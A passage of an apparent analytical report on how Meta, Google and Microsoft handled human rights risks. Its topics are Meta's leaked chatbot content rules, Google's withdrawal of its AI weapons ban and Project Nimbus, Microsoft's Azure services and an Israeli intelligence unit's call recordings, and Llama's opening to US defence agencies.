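The most serious omission from the 2025 report concerns rules that Meta's staff wrote for its chatbots. In August 2025, Reuters revealed the contents of an internal document of more than 200 pages, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour when they built and trained the chatbots.

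Meta's AI rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* (2025), which carried the Reuters investigation. Chatbots could also praise a child's attractiveness, but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. One example in the rules concerned an eight-year-old, although Meta requires Facebook and Instagram users to be at least 13. The rules also let chatbots write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

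Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said they were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which prohibit sexualised roleplay between adults and minors. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised and declined to share the updated document.

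Senator Josh Hawley (2025) objected in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* that Meta had retracted the rules only after they became public, and he told the company to preserve its records for Congress. Senator Edward Markey found it "inexplicable" that such an error could happen and again urged Meta to keep minors off its chatbots.

Meta's explanation is hard to reconcile with how the rules were approved. According to the document, the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had signed off on them. Unlike in October 2023, when Meta's tools produced output that nobody at the company had intended, employees had written down the harmful behaviour and classed it as acceptable.

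The 2025 report does not mention the document. Meta says it announced new parental controls on teenagers' use of its AI and designed the AI to respond safely when teenagers raise suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. These protections are relevant, but a reader would not learn what had gone wrong before Meta introduced them. Meta may have been cautious because Congress had asked for its records, but it could still have acknowledged facts that its spokesman had already confirmed to the press.

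Meta's 2024 report, published in December 2025, four months after the Reuters story, states that the company refined its internal guidelines on acceptable model output during 2024 to "align with international human rights standards". Meta did not name the guidelines, so they may not be the ones Reuters obtained, but the description closely matches them. Neither report explains whether Meta's human rights team, which belongs to its policy division, had reviewed the rules for children.

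## What happened when the customer was an army or a security service?

The fullest public evidence concerns Israel. Google commissioned a human rights review of a cloud contract with the Israeli government before signing it, then signed without the main restrictions the reviewers had recommended. Microsoft at first found no misuse by the Israeli military, but disabled some of its services after journalists reported that an intelligence unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on them.

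### Google's weapons ban and its replacement

Google wrote its first AI rules because of a military contract. Under Project Maven it had developed AI that analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and employees protested. Google did not renew the contract. In June 2018, after months of internal debate, it published its AI Principles, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Alongside seven general objectives, Google listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

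1. Technologies likely to cause overall harm. Where there was a material risk, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it.
2. Weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help someone do so.
3. Surveillance tools that breach international norms.
4. Anything whose purpose conflicts with established principles of international law and human rights.

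Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. It now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). These are supposed to align its work with "user goals", social responsibility, and international law and human rights. Those aims can conflict when the user is an army that wants to find targets faster, and the new wording does not rank them.

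Outsiders can check a ban more easily than a promise of due diligence. If Google had sold an AI weapon in 2019, when its ban was in force, anyone who learned of the sale could have said that Google broke its word, without seeing any internal assessment. Due diligence is a procedure that can end in a sale, so outsiders can't tell whether Google kept that promise unless it publishes what it assessed and why it went ahead.

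Still, Google's old list of bans was less strict than it looked. Its first item was a balancing test, and the others depended on how Google judged a technology's purpose or what it counted as an accepted norm. The list also did little about general-purpose cloud services, which an army can use for payroll or intelligence. The Guiding Principles require due diligence but not bans of this kind. The best arrangement would be a few firm bans, with published due diligence for everything else, but Google dropped the bans without promising to publish more.

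In *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons*, Human Rights Watch objected that Google did not explain how its products would "align with" human rights, and noted that employees had at least been able to cite the old rules when they challenged a project. Amnesty International warned in *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) that Google could now sell products that power mass surveillance and software for generating targets, and called on the company to reverse the change. In *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless" and asked Google to justify the change and set out its safeguards in detail.

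In Google's *Responsible AI*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the revision. They argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that governments and standards bodies had since published common frameworks, and that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI. They wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that "supports national security". They also said that Google would keep its work consistent with international law and human rights and weigh the benefits and risks of specific projects.

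This is a reasonable argument against a complete ban on weapons, since democracies may lawfully defend themselves. But it is a weak reason to remove the other bans, because a government that respects human rights has no need for technology whose purpose violates them.

Google's global head of human rights, Alexandria Walden, later gave evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), is dated January 2025, but Walden referred to principles updated "last year", so the hearing almost certainly took place in January 2026. She described the new principles as a combination of bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. Nobody asked her about weapons or military customers, and she did not raise them. She said Google launches products only where it has been able to assess and reduce the risks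 and monitor what happens afterwards. She was talking about product launches, but Google's largest known contract with the Israeli state falls well short of that standard.

### Project Nimbus

In May 2021 Google announced that it would take part in Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which it and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government and military. Four months earlier, Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants had warned executives that its cloud services could be linked to human rights violations, including Israeli activity in the West Bank, according to internal documents reviewed by The New York Times. Deccan Herald published the Times report as *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*.

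One of those consultants was BSR, which had also assessed Google's celebrity recognition tool. This time Google did not secure the main restrictions BSR proposed.

| BSR's advice before signing | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Withhold AI and machine learning from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers | Google had done this in other countries but did not do it in Israel |
| Write Google's AI Principles into the contract, which would rule out surveillance and weapons uses | The Israeli government did not add them |
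| Check that customers use the services as intended | Google expected to have "very limited visibility" into their use |

The phrase in the last row comes from an internal report described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025). According to the internal report, Google was also "not permitted to restrict" which services and information the government, including the defence ministry and the Israeli Security Agency, moved to its cloud.

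Whether Google could cut off an abusive customer is disputed. The documents the New York Times reviewed showed that Israel had accepted Google's right to suspend customers who broke its terms of service or acceptable use policy. But when reporters asked an Israeli finance ministry lawyer whether Google could end service to the government, he replied that under the tender "the answer is no". According to a second internal report, any conflict between Google's terms and the government's requirements would be resolved in the government's favour. Even if Google has the right to suspend service, that right is of little use, because Google can't see violations and would probably lose a dispute over what the terms mean.

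The contract also makes remedy harder. If a foreign court or prosecutor asked for data, Google would have to notify Israel and resist the request. Google staff warned that this could lead the company to breach international legal orders.

Google has said that Nimbus is not aimed at "highly sensitive, classified or military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence. That could be literally true, because the internal reports mention a separate contract for classified work, but it gives a misleading impression of who the customers are. Google expected the defence ministry to be its biggest customer under the deal, bringing in $525 million by 2028, about two-fifths of the total expected revenue. BSR had advised Google to withhold AI from the ministry.

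Judged by the Guiding Principles, Google identified the risk well and then failed to act on it. It could have refused the contract, but it accepted terms that reduced its leverage over the customers its advisers were most worried about. That choice would count against Google if anyone showed that Nimbus had contributed to abuses. EFF, a digital rights group, argued in 2026 that waiting for conclusive public evidence of misuse was "willful blindness", though it acknowledged that such evidence had not emerged for every company it criticised.

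The early review is also out of date, because Google signed the Nimbus contract before the Gaza war began in October 2023. The Asser Institute's *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* notes that companies should repeat their risk assessments when local conditions change. EFF called on Google to commission and publish an independent assessment of Nimbus. It said Google had repeatedly promised to answer its questions but had taken no meaningful action in more than a year and a half. In 2025 Alphabet's board opposed a shareholder proposal for an outside audit of how customers use its products in conflict zones. According to The Intercept, the board cited the AI Principles as a reason no further oversight was necessary, months after Google removed the bans from them.

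### Microsoft and the Israeli defence ministry

In early 2025 the Guardian and the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military had relied on Microsoft's cloud and AI during its offensive in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed the allegations internally and hired an outside firm, which it did not name, to help establish the facts. In May it said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people or that the defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. It added that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

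On 6 August the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored roughly 200 million hours of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The reporters drew on internal Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence, according to *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*. They also reported that the military had used the recordings to help choose targets, and that some Microsoft engineers knew the data included raw intelligence.

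Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, before Covington had finished, Microsoft announced that the investigators had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. Investors date Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, to June 2026. According to the summary, Covington's factual findings did not change after September.

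Microsoft used its leverage when it disabled the services, giving up business with an important government customer. Few companies have publicly done this in such a case. But it may not have helped the people in the recordings. Microsoft cites reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. Microsoft also still supplies the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation.

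### What the investigators could not see

Microsoft and Covington examined Microsoft's business data, such as internal documents, emails and staff messages, but did not look at the ministry's content. Such records can show how much storage a customer used, where it was, and which AI services the customer ran, but not whether a particular file is a phone call, who was speaking, or whether an officer used it to choose a target. Covington could therefore support part of the Guardian's story, but it could not rule out the most serious part, about targeting. The finding of "no evidence" of harm in the May announcement also means little, because most of the evidence would be in content the reviewers could not see.

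Microsoft defends the limit on privacy grounds, and privacy is itself a human right. If it opened customers' files whenever a newspaper made an allegation, hospitals and journalists could not trust it with theirs. This is a strong reason not to read content, but it does not explain why the first review failed. Microsoft credited the Guardian with information that Microsoft "could not access" because of its privacy commitments, yet the Guardian had relied partly on Microsoft's own documents. Covington also found its evidence without opening any customer files. The investors' briefing concludes that the first reviewers could have found some of the same material, and that seems right.

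Microsoft gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. Microsoft could routinely ask high-risk customers for such explanations, or include a right of inspection in their contracts.

The choice of Covington also drew criticism. Brad Smith, the Microsoft president who oversees its human rights commitments, was once a partner there. The firm had also investigated AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company in which Microsoft had invested, and found that AnyVision's technology had not been used for mass surveillance. Microsoft sold its stake anyway. In the Azure case, Covington's findings went against Microsoft's earlier conclusion, which is some evidence of independence. But Microsoft has published only its own summary of the work, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

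The summary does not classify Microsoft's role in the surveillance or discuss remedy for the people recorded. It describes a standard commercial relationship with the ministry, whereas the journalists described a customised and segregated area within Azure. If Microsoft's engineers built that area knowing what it would hold, the company arguably contributed to the surveillance and owed those people a remedy. If the ministry bought storage and misused it, Microsoft was probably only directly linked to the surveillance.

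### The five follow-up steps

Covington also suggested improvements to Microsoft's processes. Microsoft is acting on these and on ideas of its own:

1. Improve human rights checks before signing national security contracts.
2. Review how it oversees employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.
3. Review its policies periodically as projects and political conditions change, and reconsider what should trigger extra due diligence.
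4. Give employees clearer guidance on acceptable uses and on when to escalate a question.
5. Give employees more ways to report concerns about how Microsoft develops or deploys technology.

The second step addresses a problem few human rights policies mention: an employee with a foreign security clearance may learn what a customer is doing and be unable to tell the employer. Google's Nimbus documents describe a team of cleared Israeli employees who would receive information that Israel could not share with Google itself. Microsoft has not said whether anything similar happened there.

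The third step could matter most, because a contract that looked harmless when Microsoft signed it can become dangerous once a war starts. But Microsoft has set no public deadlines for any of the unfinished work. The clearest completed change is the reporting channel, which Microsoft opened in November 2025 and which employees can use anonymously.

Microsoft fired four workers in 2025 who had taken part in protests over Gaza, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The investors argue that the firings appear retaliatory and may discourage internal reports. Even if Microsoft fired the workers for how they protested rather than for what they said, other employees may not see the difference when deciding whether to report a customer.

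### The shareholder proposals

Some investors had doubted Microsoft's due diligence before the phone-call story appeared. On 1 July 2025, five weeks earlier, 59 shareholders led by the Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary filed a proposal for that year's annual meeting. They asked for a report on how effectively Microsoft prevents, identifies and addresses customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services. After the September announcement, supporters had a stronger argument because journalists had found misuse that Microsoft's own due diligence had missed.

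The board opposed the proposal. Microsoft called its due diligence programme "longstanding" and "robust" and said it was "already doing what the proposal seeks". It cited its public reporting, its contract terms and outside assessments, including the 2024 studies of the whole business and of generative AI. Neither study focused specifically on military customers, whom Foley Hoag had also left out in 2023. The board showed that Microsoft has a process, but the shareholders had asked whether it works, and the Israeli case was good evidence that it had not worked.

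Other opponents thought the proposal was unfair to Israel. ADL, which campaigns against antisemitism, said the proposal's sponsors had designed it to target the country, and the proxy adviser Glass Lewis also recommended voting against it. Israel was the main example, but the proposal also cited Chinese start-ups that Microsoft had supported and that later worked with police in Xinjiang. The report it requested would have covered customers everywhere.

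The proposal won 26.34 percent of the votes at the meeting on 5 December 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). An earlier proposal, for an independent report on government and defence customers, had won 20.43 percent, according to PRI's *Defense Customer Use of Microsoft Technology*. The 2025 proposal failed, but a quarter of the votes is substantial support for a proposal that management opposed. Two proposals about censorship each won less than 1 percent on the same day.

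Microsoft shareholders will vote on a revised proposal on 8 December 2026. Its sponsors hold more than $300 million in Microsoft shares, almost four times as much as in 2025. The Guardian's role is central to the argument in the new text, which IPJC published. The sponsors also criticise Microsoft because, in its 2026 summary, it took no responsibility for the harm and did not say whether the military used the recordings to choose targets.

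### Llama and the US military

In November 2024, Meta opened Llama to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors, an exception to the model's Acceptable Use Policy, which otherwise prohibits military use. The AI chapter of Meta's human rights report for 2024 does not mention the decision, and the company lists no published assessment of it.

Meta may have internally reviewed its decision to give the agencies access to Llama, but it published nothing about it. It had less excuse than usual for this, because it knew which agencies were getting access and could have set conditions for them. Meta cannot switch off a copy of Llama that an agency has downloaded, and it would have no billing records to examine if a newspaper reported abuse.
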